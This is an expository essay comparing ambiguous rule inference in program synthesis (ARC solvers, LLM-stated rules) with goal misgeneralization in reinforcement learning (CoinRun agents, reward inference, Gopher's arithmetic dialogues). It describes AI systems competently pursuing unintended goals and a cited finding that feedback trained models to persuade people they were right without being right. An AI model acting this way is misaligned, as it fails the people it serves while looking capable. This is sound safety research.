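Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, also count votes from programs that don't fit all the examples. Their ARC system, SOAR, samples 3,000 programs for each puzzle. It then makes 3,000 attempts to improve them by showing the language model which example outputs a program got wrong. SOAR runs all these programs on the test input and submits the two output grids with the highest scores.

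The paper gives two different formulas for the score. In the main text, it is the sum of the accuracies, on the examples, of all programs that produced the grid. In the appendix, it is the number of those programs plus 1,000 times their average accuracy. Suppose ten consistent programs produce grid A, and forty programs that each get a third of the examples right produce grid B:

| Formula | Grid A | Grid B | Winner |
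|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of accuracies | 10 | 13.3 | B |
| Number of programs + 1,000 × average accuracy | 1,010 | 373 | A |

With the sum, a large group of partly correct programs can outscore a smaller group of consistent ones. The appendix formula makes this much less likely. If every program is consistent, both formulas favour the grid that the most programs produce.

SOAR also trains its language models on the programs they write. Pourcel and colleagues pooled programs from five models and solved 52% of the evaluation puzzles by vote. At least one program produced the right grid for 57.25% of the puzzles, so the vote failed on about one in eleven of the puzzles it could have solved.

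### When the guidance model decides

The table compares these selection rules. A tie means that two consistent programs give different outputs on the new input.

| Selection rule | Who uses it | What settles a tie | Does the guidance model decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the first consistent program | Menon and colleagues | Position in a search order based on learned clue weights | Yes |
| Rank by a learned score | Singh and Gulwani; Ellis and Gulwani | Learned weights for features of the program or its behaviour | No, a separate learned model does |
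| Keep a random consistent program | Li and Ellis; Li and colleagues in their main experiments | Chance, with odds set by how often the model writes each rule | Yes, but only the odds |
| Take a majority vote over outputs | Li and colleagues in their largest runs; Pourcel and colleagues with weighted votes | The number of sampled programs behind each output | Yes, if there are enough samples |
| Rank by the program prior | DreamCoder | The probability of each program under the library | Partly, when search time is limited |

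Li and Ellis see the neural network's role as more modest, writing that it "only needs to act as a heuristic proposer of solutions" because the system can check each proposal against the examples. The check does remove programs that contradict the examples, however much probability the network assigns them, but it cannot choose between "last" and "largest", which both pass. In their system, the proportions in which the network proposes these programs then determine the odds of each answer.

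In FlashFill's learned ranking, a learned model chooses the program after the search, so the choice isn't made by a guidance model, and search order cannot keep a consistent program from being ranked. In Ellis and Gulwani's system, the hand-written simplicity score also matters because it affects which 10,000 candidates the learned score can choose from.

Even when the guidance model makes the choice, a preference for short programs can influence that choice through training. SOAR's vote ignores program length. But when Pourcel and colleagues choose training data from equally accurate programs, they favour the ones with fewer characters, because training on long programs made the models slower to run. If "last" is usually shorter than "largest", the training data will contain more examples of "last", and the next model will probably write it more often.

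SOAR also continues training on the evaluation puzzles, without access to their answers. It uses the voting scores to decide how many programs from each group to train on. In the list example, the sum of accuracies gives "last" a score of 45 and "largest" a score of 15, so about three quarters of the programs drawn this way follow "last". The appendix formula gives them 1,045 and 1,015, so the split is almost equal. The appendix formula is meant to penalise inaccurate programs, but it would therefore also help keep the less common rule in the training data.

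Pourcel and colleagues found that SOAR's programs for solved puzzles became more similar to one another over repeated rounds of training. If the model has stopped writing programs that use the "largest" rule, voting or ranking cannot select one. But the similarity measure compares the programs' code, so it cannot show whether the model has lost a rival rule or only different ways to write the same rule.

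## Intended and unintended rules that fit the same examples

A majority vote can leave a system with two popular answers, and sometimes both are reasonable. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening with an ARC puzzle in which the solver has to extend blue lines across a grid and turn some red boxes blue. A box turns blue if a line goes through it. It's unclear from the three example pairs what happens to a box that a line only touches, and the test grid contains such a box.

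VARC is an image network that predicts output grids directly, without writing a program. It makes 510 predictions from shifted and enlarged copies of the test grid and submits the two most frequent answers. On this puzzle, its first guess fit the rule that requires "goes through", and its second fit the rule that requires only "touches". ARC allows two guesses, so VARC could submit an answer for each rule, whereas a system that returns a single program would have to choose one.

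The person who made this puzzle had to draw the test output, so they had in mind a rule that covered the touched box. But two people could draw the same three example pairs while intending different rules, one meaning "goes through" and the other "touches". The intended rule is therefore a fact about the person who made the puzzle, and a solver can infer it only by combining the examples with some knowledge of what people usually mean.

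Sometimes the person giving the examples hasn't decided what the program should do with every input. Someone who fills a spreadsheet column from two examples may never have thought about an odd row that arrives a month later. If so, two programs that differ only on that row fit the person's intention equally well.

Puzzle designers try to prevent unintended rules from fitting their examples. In *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, the designers add or change examples whenever they notice a plausible rival rule. If several rules still fit, they count the "human-aligned" one as correct. They also showed the solutions to the people who had taken the test, and nobody reported an ambiguous answer. *ARCANA* says that this leaves one rule per puzzle, but the process can rule out only the rivals the designers noticed, because a lookup table still fits any set of examples.

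### Asking models for their rules

Matching a hidden test output is weak evidence that a solver followed the intended rule, because an unintended rule can produce the same grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues therefore asked models to state the rule as well as give the output. They used the 480 tasks from *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023), each of which focuses on one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

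The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the main comparison, the models received each grid as rows of digits, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a colour. For people, the researchers used unpublished answers from the 2023 study, whose participants had seen the grids as pictures. They then sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

- *Correct-intended* rules fit the examples and use the concept that the designers had in mind.
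- *Correct-unintended* rules fit the examples but rely on something else.
- *Incorrect* rules do not fit the examples.

A correct-unintended rule is a program, written in English, that fits the examples but isn't the intended one. Classifying rules takes judgment, but four people who independently classified the same 192 rules agreed with one another about 85% of the time.

One task asks the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude gave almost exactly this rule. Gemini's rule sorted the shapes by size, "then by their color value in ascending order as a tie-breaker", and removed the first two. This rule fits every example, but Gemini's output grid was wrong. The "color value" is the digit that stands for a colour in the text file, and the designers chose these digits arbitrarily. Swapping the digits for two colours throughout the file would not change which objects are at the top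 and bottom, but it might change which ones Gemini's rule removes. A person looking at the picture could not form this rule, because the picture doesn't show which colour has the higher digit.

Another task is to find the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. In a row such as 1, 4, 7, every value occurs once and the values ascend, so the second smallest is also the middle one, just as the last value in an ascending list is also the largest. In the row 4, 1, 7, the rule still returns 4, although the middle value is 1. The unintended rule gave the right answer on the task's test grid, so a score based only on outputs would have counted it as a success.

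The table shows the results for digit input, with a medium amount of reasoning and access to Python. The last four columns divide the correct outputs.

| Solver | Correct outputs | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
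| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Unintended and incorrect rules together account for about 27% of the correct outputs of o3 and Gemini, 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. Only the unintended rules result from underspecification, because the examples contradict the incorrect ones.

Beger and colleagues also classified the rules behind the models' wrong outputs, and 52.1% of o3's were correct-unintended. In numbers of tasks, o3 stated the intended rule about 275 times and gave the right grid in about 264 of those cases. It stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples about 137 times, and gave the right grid in 76 of those cases and the wrong one in 61, so checking a single hidden output exposed fewer than half of these rules. Li and colleagues counted a sampled program as a false positive only if its test output was wrong, so their figure of 9% leaves out any program that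 reached the right grid by an unintended rule.

Unintended rules were most common in tasks about overlapping shapes, where the solver must work out which shape is at the top or bottom. With digit input, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the examples in these tasks were unintended. For instance, Claude identified the bottom shape by choosing the colour with the lowest density, where density is the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works because the shapes on top hide some of the bottom shape's cells. It would also have worked on the task's other test grids, but it would fail if the bottom shape were almost fully visible and a shape above it were hollow.

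Across many tasks, the models repeatedly used a few concepts, such as bounding rectangles, neighbouring cells and paths to the edge of the grid. These concepts seem to work much like DreamCoder's library functions. For example, a model that can easily express density but not depth will tend to write a rule based on density for a stack of shapes.

### Limits of the comparison with people

The figure of 7% for people is less certain than the figures for the models. The researchers could not classify 18.8% of the rules behind people's correct outputs because they were missing or unclear. If these rules resemble the classified ones, the human figure is about 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, about the same as for o3. This is unlikely but possible. The 2023 study also did not collect rules for wrong outputs, so nobody can repeat the calculation of 76 against 61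 for people.

Another problem is that people saw colours while the models saw digits, and people who worked from digits might also have noticed that one number was always larger. Beger and colleagues did not test people on digits, but they did give the models pictures. Only 29.2% of o3's outputs were then correct, and 19.3% of those correct outputs were still based on an unintended rule. So the digits cannot explain all of o3's unintended rules, but these results are hard to interpret because the models misread many of the pictures.

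In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?, and gave puzzles from the first edition of ARC to a later model, GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from an average of 79% over two runs to 65%. A rule about objects should still work after this change, since the grids have the same structure. The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits and might be using numerical shortcuts. The model could also be worse at reading grids of unfamiliar symbols, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

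A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer. In more than 90% of the cases examined, the output grid matched the stated rule, even when the grid was wrong. This makes the rules useful evidence, but a model could produce a grid in some other way and then describe it accurately.

The models' rules also varied between runs. When 48 test cases were run three times, each model's rule stayed in the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall percentages barely changed. A model is therefore better described as having some probability of stating an unintended rule on a given task than as having learned one. All three models in the main comparison date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

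### Testing programs on newly generated grids

Another way to find out which rule a model has inferred is to ask it for a program and run that program on many more inputs. *PotARCin*, a benchmark released by Beger, Yi and Mitchell in September 2026, does this for the 400 public training puzzles of the first ARC edition. It uses two programs for each puzzle, a *generator* that produces new input-output pairs and a *verifier* that applies the designated rule to any input grid. A model sees the usual example pairs and writes a Python program. The researchers run this program on the examples, the original test grid, about 250 stored pairs and 50 new ones from the generator.

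They also made 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC, because the models had probably seen the public ones during training. The table gives the percentage of puzzles for which each model produced the right test grid and, when asked separately, a correct program.

| Model | Test grid, ARC | Program, ARC | Test grid, P-ARC | Program, P-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 45% | 12% |
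| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 31% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 64% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 17% | 10% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 24% | 6% |

Four of the five models did worse when they had to write a program for the ARC puzzles. Claude's score fell by 21 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by 11. About 84% of the failed ARC programs ran but returned a wrong grid, while the rest crashed or did not load. The researchers do not say how many of the failed programs reproduced the original examples, so the failure rates of 21% to 43% on ARC are only an upper limit on how often a model wrote a program that fit the original examples but failed on the new grids.

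Beger and colleagues then ran the programs on grids from a different generator, and the programs' accuracy fell to roughly 3%. The first generator, from ARC-GEN, is designed to keep new grids close to the original examples, while the second, from RE-ARC, produces a wider variety.

ARC-GEN and RE-ARC treat puzzle a85d4709 differently. In the puzzle's examples, every grid is 3 × 3 and has one grey cell in each row. The column of the grey cell determines the colour that fills the row. ARC-GEN keeps this format. RE-ARC also makes wider grids, in which it divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to the region that contains the differently coloured cell.

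On a 3 × 3 grid, "column" and "region" mean the same thing. If a row is six cells wide and the odd cell is second, a program that uses the column number picks the second colour, while RE-ARC's rule picks the first because the cell is in the left third. If the odd cell is fifth, the column program may have no colour to return. Both rules fit all the original examples, which give a solver no reason to consider wide grids.

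For this reason, the researchers see the fall to 3% as support for testing programs on grids that resemble the original examples, not simply as a measure of model error. In terms of the definition of underspecification, only the set X of inputs changed, while the examples and programs stayed the same. Many programs that were right on one choice of X were wrong on the other.

Preferring the narrower generator is reasonable, but such a generator can reproduce accidental features of the examples. For the two list examples, it might produce only ascending lists, where the last element is also the largest, so the results would not show which of the two rules a program follows. A broad generator can instead penalise a solver for failing to guess a decision that the examples never suggested.

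Some programs written by people also computed a close variant of the intended rule. The researchers found these among their candidate verifiers, some of which were entries to a "code golf" contest for short programs that solve ARC puzzles. After testing the candidates, the researchers had at least one acceptable verifier for 394 of the 400 puzzles and wrote the other six themselves.

The benchmark also provides evidence about whether a model uses one consistent rule for a puzzle. In separate requests, models judged whether new pairs followed the rule, made up their own pairs, and worked backwards from an output to a possible input. When a model had written a program that passed the ARC puzzle's examples and test but then answered one of these other requests wrongly, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. Most of these errors therefore did not come from applying the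 rule the model had written, so that rule is not a reliable guide to how the model will answer other requests about the puzzle.

### Which wrong answers people give

If the intended rule depends on what people tend to mean, it matters how much people agree on the rule behind the same examples. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested 260 people on up to 75 ARC puzzles each, with three attempts per puzzle. The average success rate was about 90% in a supervised group of 40 and about 80% in an online group of 220.

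Participants often made the same mistakes. Ahn and colleagues called a wrong grid a common error if at least five people submitted it on their first attempt. In one online puzzle about completing a rotated pattern, 54 people gave the correct answer, while 71 gave one of three common wrong answers. In another, the solver had to turn every connected group of fewer than three cells green. Two wrong grids recurred, and most people who submitted them drew them quickly and directly, as if following a definite rule.

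*Fast and flexible* (2021), by Johnson, Vong, Lake and Gureckis, describes a similar pattern. In a puzzle about lining up boxes, people who answered incorrectly still tended to get the shapes, colours and position along one axis right. Programs from an ARC contest got the colours right but stretched some of the shapes, and one shape appeared to wrap around the edge of the grid. *H-ARC* (2024), which tested 1,729 people on the first edition of ARC, also concludes that humans and machines make different kinds of errors.

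Human errors can also mislead models. In PotARCin, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of grids followed a puzzle's rule. On the public puzzles, it wrongly accepted 8.2% of pairs that contained a human error from H-ARC, but only 1.9% of pairs in which the researchers had substituted another grid's output. On the new puzzles, the figures were 47.2% and 3.3%. Beger and colleagues suggest that many human errors come from a related reading of the rule or a subtle slip. The 47.2% figure is partly by design, because the puzzles' creators made up some of those errors.

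These findings do not show that people's wrong answers usually follow a rule that fits the examples. Ahn and colleagues say that some of the assumptions behind the shared errors did not strictly match the example grids. A person who makes such an assumption has overlooked evidence, rather than chosen between two rules that fit, such as "touches" and "goes through". Other errors involve no alternative rule. In a sample of human errors on ConceptARC, Moskvichev and colleagues found many careless slips, such as a grid one row too large. Some people gave up and copied the input, and others clearly understood the concept but applied it wrongly. Still, the shared errors are good evidence that people approach these puzzles with similar expectations, which make it possible to guess another person's intention from three pairs of grids.

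Researchers can also measure such expectations directly. In the number game, a person sees a few numbers from a hidden set and judges which other numbers belong to it. The set might follow a rule, such as "even numbers", or be an interval, such as "between 10 and 20". *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a statistical model to the answers of people and of GPT. The best fit gave rules a weight of 0.9 for people and 1 for GPT, so people gave intervals some weight and GPT gave them none. On ConceptARC, the models differed from people by relying more on surface features. In the number game, GPT differed by relying too heavily on rules, so machines are not simply less abstract than people.

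### Mistake or different reading?

Beger and colleagues describe correct-unintended rules as a mismatch with the rules the designers intended, not as incorrect. A good argument for this view is that Gemini's colour-code rule reproduced every example, which is all that programming by example usually requires. The digits were part of the input, and the pattern in them was real. In scientific work, a researcher may want to find a pattern that no person would have noticed.

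The opposing argument is that a solver of ARC puzzles has more information than the examples, because the puzzles draw on shared ideas about objects, numbers and space. Beger and colleagues add the convention that a simple combination of these ideas is a better description than a complicated one if both fit. A solver that knows this has evidence against a rule about colour codes before it sees any grid. On this view, Gemini's rule fitted the examples but was a poor inference from everything Gemini could have known. In o3's results, unintended rules also led to the wrong grid about 45% of the time.

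But shared assumptions do not settle every case. "Goes through" and "touches" are both short rules about lines, boxes and contact, and neither seems much more natural than the other. Only one matches the answer key, but a solver who chose the wrong one would have reasoned no worse than one who happened to choose the right one. The same is true of a program that relies on column position in puzzle a85d4709 and then fails on a wide RE-ARC grid.

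Claude's density rule is harder to judge. It agrees with the intended rule on the examples and on every test grid for the task, so it is good enough for someone who only needs those outputs. But anyone who wants the program to handle new stacks of shapes will sooner or later have one with a hollow shape on top, and the rule will fail. The rule is also unsatisfying for people who want an explanation they can follow, since density is a strange way to decide which shape lies underneath.

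It seems best to call an unintended rule a mistake only when the solver had evidence that the person meant a different rule. By this standard, the colour-code rule is a mistake and "touches" is a legitimate reading, even if it doesn't match the answer key. A better prior, such as one trained on puzzles with shuffled colour codes, could prevent mistakes like the colour-code rule. But no general improvement in the solver would reveal what a particular person meant by a box that a line only touches, so that person has to supply another example or answer a question.

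## How far goal misgeneralization is the same problem

A similar ambiguity arises when researchers train an agent with rewards instead of examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. It learns a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each situation. Sometimes a policy that earned high reward in training remains skilful in a new situation but pursues a goal the researchers did not intend, which is called *goal misgeneralization*.

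Two papers first described goal misgeneralization in full. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) named the problem and gave a definition that covers any learning system. In Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent trained on a reward R misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of R in a new environment because it still acts capably but seems to be pursuing a different reward, R′.

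Two other failures can look much the same from outside. One is a wrongly specified reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that they were right, but no better at being right. The other is a loss of competence, where the agent does nothing sensible in the new situation. Take a game in which the designers want the agent to collect a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and then move the coin:

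| Failure | What the agent does | Skill | Training reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward (for reaching the right end) | Runs to the right end | Kept | High |
| Loss of competence | Gets stuck or dies | Lost | Low |
| Goal misgeneralization | Runs past the coin to the right end | Kept | Low |

The agent behaves the same way in the first and third rows, but the designers have to fix different things. In the first row, they must change the reward. The reward in the third row is already right because the agent receives it if and only if it collects the coin, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) puts it.

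Loss of competence needs yet another remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model should make the agent more competent in new environments, but an agent with the wrong goal will also reach that goal more reliably.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game in this example, a simple platform game called CoinRun. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. Software generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they like.

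Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before.

The 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position relative to the end. The agent learned from them to handle new terrain, but they did not help distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", just as more ascending lists do not help distinguish "last" from "largest". When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000), the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. Randomizing the coin's position in a larger share of levels helped further.

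An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it occasionally, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often a character would touch an invisible coin. Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin touched the visible coin slightly more often than this, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They varied the training differently, by letting the coin appear anywhere in the last part of each level. Using the last 20% was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

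"Go right" and "go to the wall" also produce the same behavior in normal levels, so to find out which wrong goal the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right. But the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained on the same levels.

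### The shared argument

The explanation of this result has four premises:

1. Training constrains behaviour only in the situations that it tests.
2. In those situations, several goals call for the same behaviour, although they call for different behaviour elsewhere.
3. The learner's own preferences, such as which features it picks up most easily, determine which of these goals it acquires.
4. In new situations, the learner pursues that goal competently.

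If the preferences in the third premise favour an unintended goal, goal misgeneralization follows. Langosco and colleagues describe CoinRun as a case of underspecification, citing D'Amour and colleagues. They call the failure unavoidable when the learner's biases don't match the intended behaviour.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make part of this argument exact. They write U for the training objective, Ũ for some other objective, and S for the set of conditions under which training takes place. Their definitions are, in slightly simplified form:

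- *Goal-environment ambiguity*: training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, under every condition in S, exactly the same policies are best for U and for Ũ.
- *Substantial divergence*: Ũ diverges substantially from U if there is some condition under which every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U.
- *Goal misgeneralization*: an agent misgeneralizes its goal on new conditions if it follows a best policy for U throughout S, but on the new conditions follows a best policy for Ũ that does very badly by U.

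Their Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may output any agent that does as well as possible throughout S. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such a method may output an agent that misgeneralizes its goal. Under the training conditions, the best policies for Ũ are also the best for U, so the method may output an agent that always does the best thing for Ũ. That agent does very badly by U under the condition where the objectives diverge.

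In one of their examples, developers use an engineer's labels, all of them accurate, to train a model to predict whether code is correct. The model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both policies are perfect in training, and they differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

The lemma also applies to the list example. Let S contain only ascending lists, let U reward returning the largest element and let Ũ reward returning the last. Any policy that is optimal for one on S is optimal for the other, but on [5, 3] U rewards returning 5 and Ũ rewards returning 3. The lemma shows only that the method *may* fail, because it assumes the method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training. Program learners are seldom indifferent, since most have a prior or a guidance model that favours one consistent program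 over another. So perfect training performance alone does not guarantee success, but the lemma leaves open whether a learner with the right preferences would always succeed.

### The first three premises for synthesized programs

The first premise applies unchanged, since a program learner checks its candidates only on the given inputs. Shah and colleagues describe a case about halfway between the two fields. They gave a language model, Gopher, ten written examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknowns and then gave the answer. The rules "ask for every unknown" and "always ask something first" both fit all ten examples. The model behaved properly on expressions with one unknown and with three, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6. A programming-by-example system could make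 the same mistake from the same ten dialogues, although this case involved no written program and no reward.

The second premise also holds for programs, and holds more exactly. If one example separates two programs, a strict program learner eliminates the wrong one. In reinforcement learning, a rare situation that separates two goals affects the average reward only slightly, so training may never correct the agent's behaviour there. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a small world with apples that gave a reward, monsters to avoid, and shields that protected against monsters but gave no reward. Agents trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include a world without monsters, did not.

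*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calculates when levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute are too rare for training to rule out the substitute. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels separates the two goals. An agent that pursues the substitute loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training stops within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, nothing in training excludes that agent. For example, if 1% of levels separate the goals and ε is 0.02, the agent can ignore the intended goal completely.

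They then tested this in three kinds of maze, with separating levels making up anything from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In one maze a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in a corner, and ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The figure was also about 10% when the task was to open chests and the substitute was to hoard keys. It was about 1% when the cheese usually lay on a dish. So the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun is not a general threshold. (Their remedy is to have an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short.)

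A program learner with ε = 0 avoids this particular problem, but one whose code allows exceptions can keep "last" despite one or two counterexamples.

The third premise has the most direct experimental support. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one target, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned two in sequence. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had been trained on. Training had not specified which object an agent should choose when it faced, say, a red ring and a blue cross.

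The agents nevertheless chose consistently. Brown and Young fitted a single score per object for each agent, using some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference in a similar test, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The learner's preferences do determine which goal it pursues, but since both teams used image-processing networks in mazes, nobody should expect to guess those preferences from the general type of network.

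What an agent learns to seek can also depend on the order of training. In Brown and Young's experiments, agents still sought a feature from the first stage to some extent after the second, even if the second target lacked it. If both targets shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger and hindered learning of the new feature. DreamCoder's library similarly depends on early tasks.

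For language models, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives an account even closer to program sampling. If a model already behaves like a mixture of policies, further training may change which of them it expresses without changing the policies themselves. A language model that sometimes writes "last" and sometimes "largest" for the same examples is such a mixture. The paper supports the idea with mathematics for a toy model in which the component policies are fixed, so how well it describes a large model remains an open question.

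### Programs that pursue a goal

The fourth premise is harder to satisfy. On [5, 3], last(x) returns 3 without any error, and one could say it competently pursues the goal of returning the last element. Shah and colleagues' definition permits this, because it requires only that the system's behaviour can be viewed as solving some task well and that quick tuning could make it do the intended task. The system needs no internal representation of a goal, and their cases even include an image classifier that detected rulers instead of tumours in photographs of skin.

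But if that is all a goal is, every program has one, because every program is perfect at doing what it does. Friedl and colleagues' definition is loose in the same way, because for any behaviour one can invent an objective that rewards exactly that behaviour. Both definitions need a limit on which goals count.

Langosco and colleagues use a probability calculation to decide when an agent counts as having a goal. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some square on the grid with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary table of reactions to what it sees. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability, so lower scores mean more probable paths. In a small test, paths that led to the wrong square scored 14.1 assuming a goal and 30 assuming a table, while paths from an agent that had lost its way scored 72 and 69. These scores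 are description lengths, up to the choice of units, so an agent counts as having a goal when the goal gives a shorter description of its movements than a table does. Finding a goal in behaviour therefore requires a prior over goals, just as finding a rule in examples requires a prior over programs.

By this standard, a program that picks an element from a list is a poor candidate, because it never has to take a different route to the same result. A program that steers a character through new terrain does have to, and researchers have built systems that infer such programs from examples of someone else's behaviour.

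*Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that infers policies for six games played by clicking on a grid, using between one and five demonstrations. The policies are logical combinations of small programs that each test a condition, such as "the cell to the right of the click is empty". The prior favours policies with fewer and simpler tests. With five demonstrations or fewer, the learned policies could win every test game, including games on boards quite unlike those demonstrated. Convolutional neural networks trained on the same demonstrations failed to generalize.

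The fourth premise requires this competence, which could serve the wrong goal. In one of the games, Reach for the Star, the player has to build a kind of staircase. If the star had been on the right in every demonstration, "build towards the right" would have fitted as well as "build towards the star", and the learner might have built staircases skilfully but in the wrong direction when the star was on the left.

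Other systems infer a reward function, which a planner or a trained agent then acts on. Shah and colleagues give a small example in which an assistant learns to book flights for a user named Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it searches for weights that predict her past choices. Alice dislikes all three, and her true weights are −5 for each stop, −3 for a night flight and −1 for each unit of cost. In both of her past choices she took the only non-stop flight, which happened to be at night and was not the cheapest. Weights of −5 for each stop, +2 for a night flight and +1 for each unit of cost predict these choices just as well.

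Suppose she now has two non-stop flights available, a day flight at a cost of 4 and a night flight at a cost of 9. Her true weights score them −4 and −12, so she wants the day flight. The learned weights score them 4 and 11, so the assistant books the night flight. Its comparison is correct given those weights, but it picks the flight she likes less. The learner uses no neural network and simply searches for a formula that fits the examples, so this is both programming by example and goal misgeneralization.

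*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) does the same with Python code and a language model. The system receives recordings of an expert at work and, as negative examples, recordings of random behaviour. The model writes candidate reward functions, and the system rates each function's fitness by how well it gives high values to the expert's states and low values to the others. The model then receives the states that a function got wrong and rewrites that function. After several rounds, the system keeps the fittest function and trains an agent on it. It adds the states this agent visits to the negative examples, since the reward function may handle some of them badly, and repeats the cycle.

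In simulated robot tasks, agents trained on the inferred rewards scored fairly close to agents trained on the true ones. A four-legged robot scored 6,085 with a reward inferred by one of the language models, compared with 6,239 for the true reward, and a humanoid scored 5,921 compared with 6,455. These tests used the same environments as the demonstrations, so they could not detect a reward function that was correct in those environments but wrong in others.

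Langosco and colleagues point out that researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have long known about this difficulty, and distinguish two versions of it. In the first, two reward functions are equivalent in every situation, for instance because one is double the other. This does no harm, and corresponds to having two pieces of code for one function. In the second, the reward functions recommend the same behaviour in everything observed so far but differ elsewhere, which corresponds to the case of "last" and "largest".

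So synthesized policies and rewards can meet all four premises, but a list function meets the fourth only weakly. Underspecification becomes goal misgeneralization when the chosen candidate can also overcome obstacles. List programs and policies are chosen from examples in the same way, but a wrong policy uses whatever skill it has to bring about a wrong result, rather than just returning a wrong number as a list program would.

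### goto(coin) or goto(right_end)

CoinRun makes a convenient test case for a program learner. Imagine a language of eight equally likely symbols that includes goto, coin and right_end, where goto plans a route to its target and avoids obstacles. The demonstrations show a character reaching a coin at the right-hand end. Two programs fit:

- goto(coin)
- goto(right_end)

Each program has two symbols and takes 6 bits. Description length was 21 bits shorter for "last" than for "largest", but here it doesn't distinguish the programs. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because both programs permit the same moves in every level shown. For the same reason, a likelihood like the one Silver and colleagues use, which is higher for policies that permit fewer alternative moves, doesn't help either.

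The system's next step then determines which program it chooses. If it returns the first program that fits, the choice may depend on the order of the symbols in a table. If it has a learned library, the choice depends on its past tasks. For example, if earlier solutions used coin as a target twelve times and right_end three times, the library favours goto(coin) by four to one, or 2 bits. A library learned from racing games would probably favour goto(right_end). A language model that writes the code might well produce goto(coin), because people who write about games mention coins as things to collect. If that is the reason, renaming the coin object_3 could remove the bias without changing the game.

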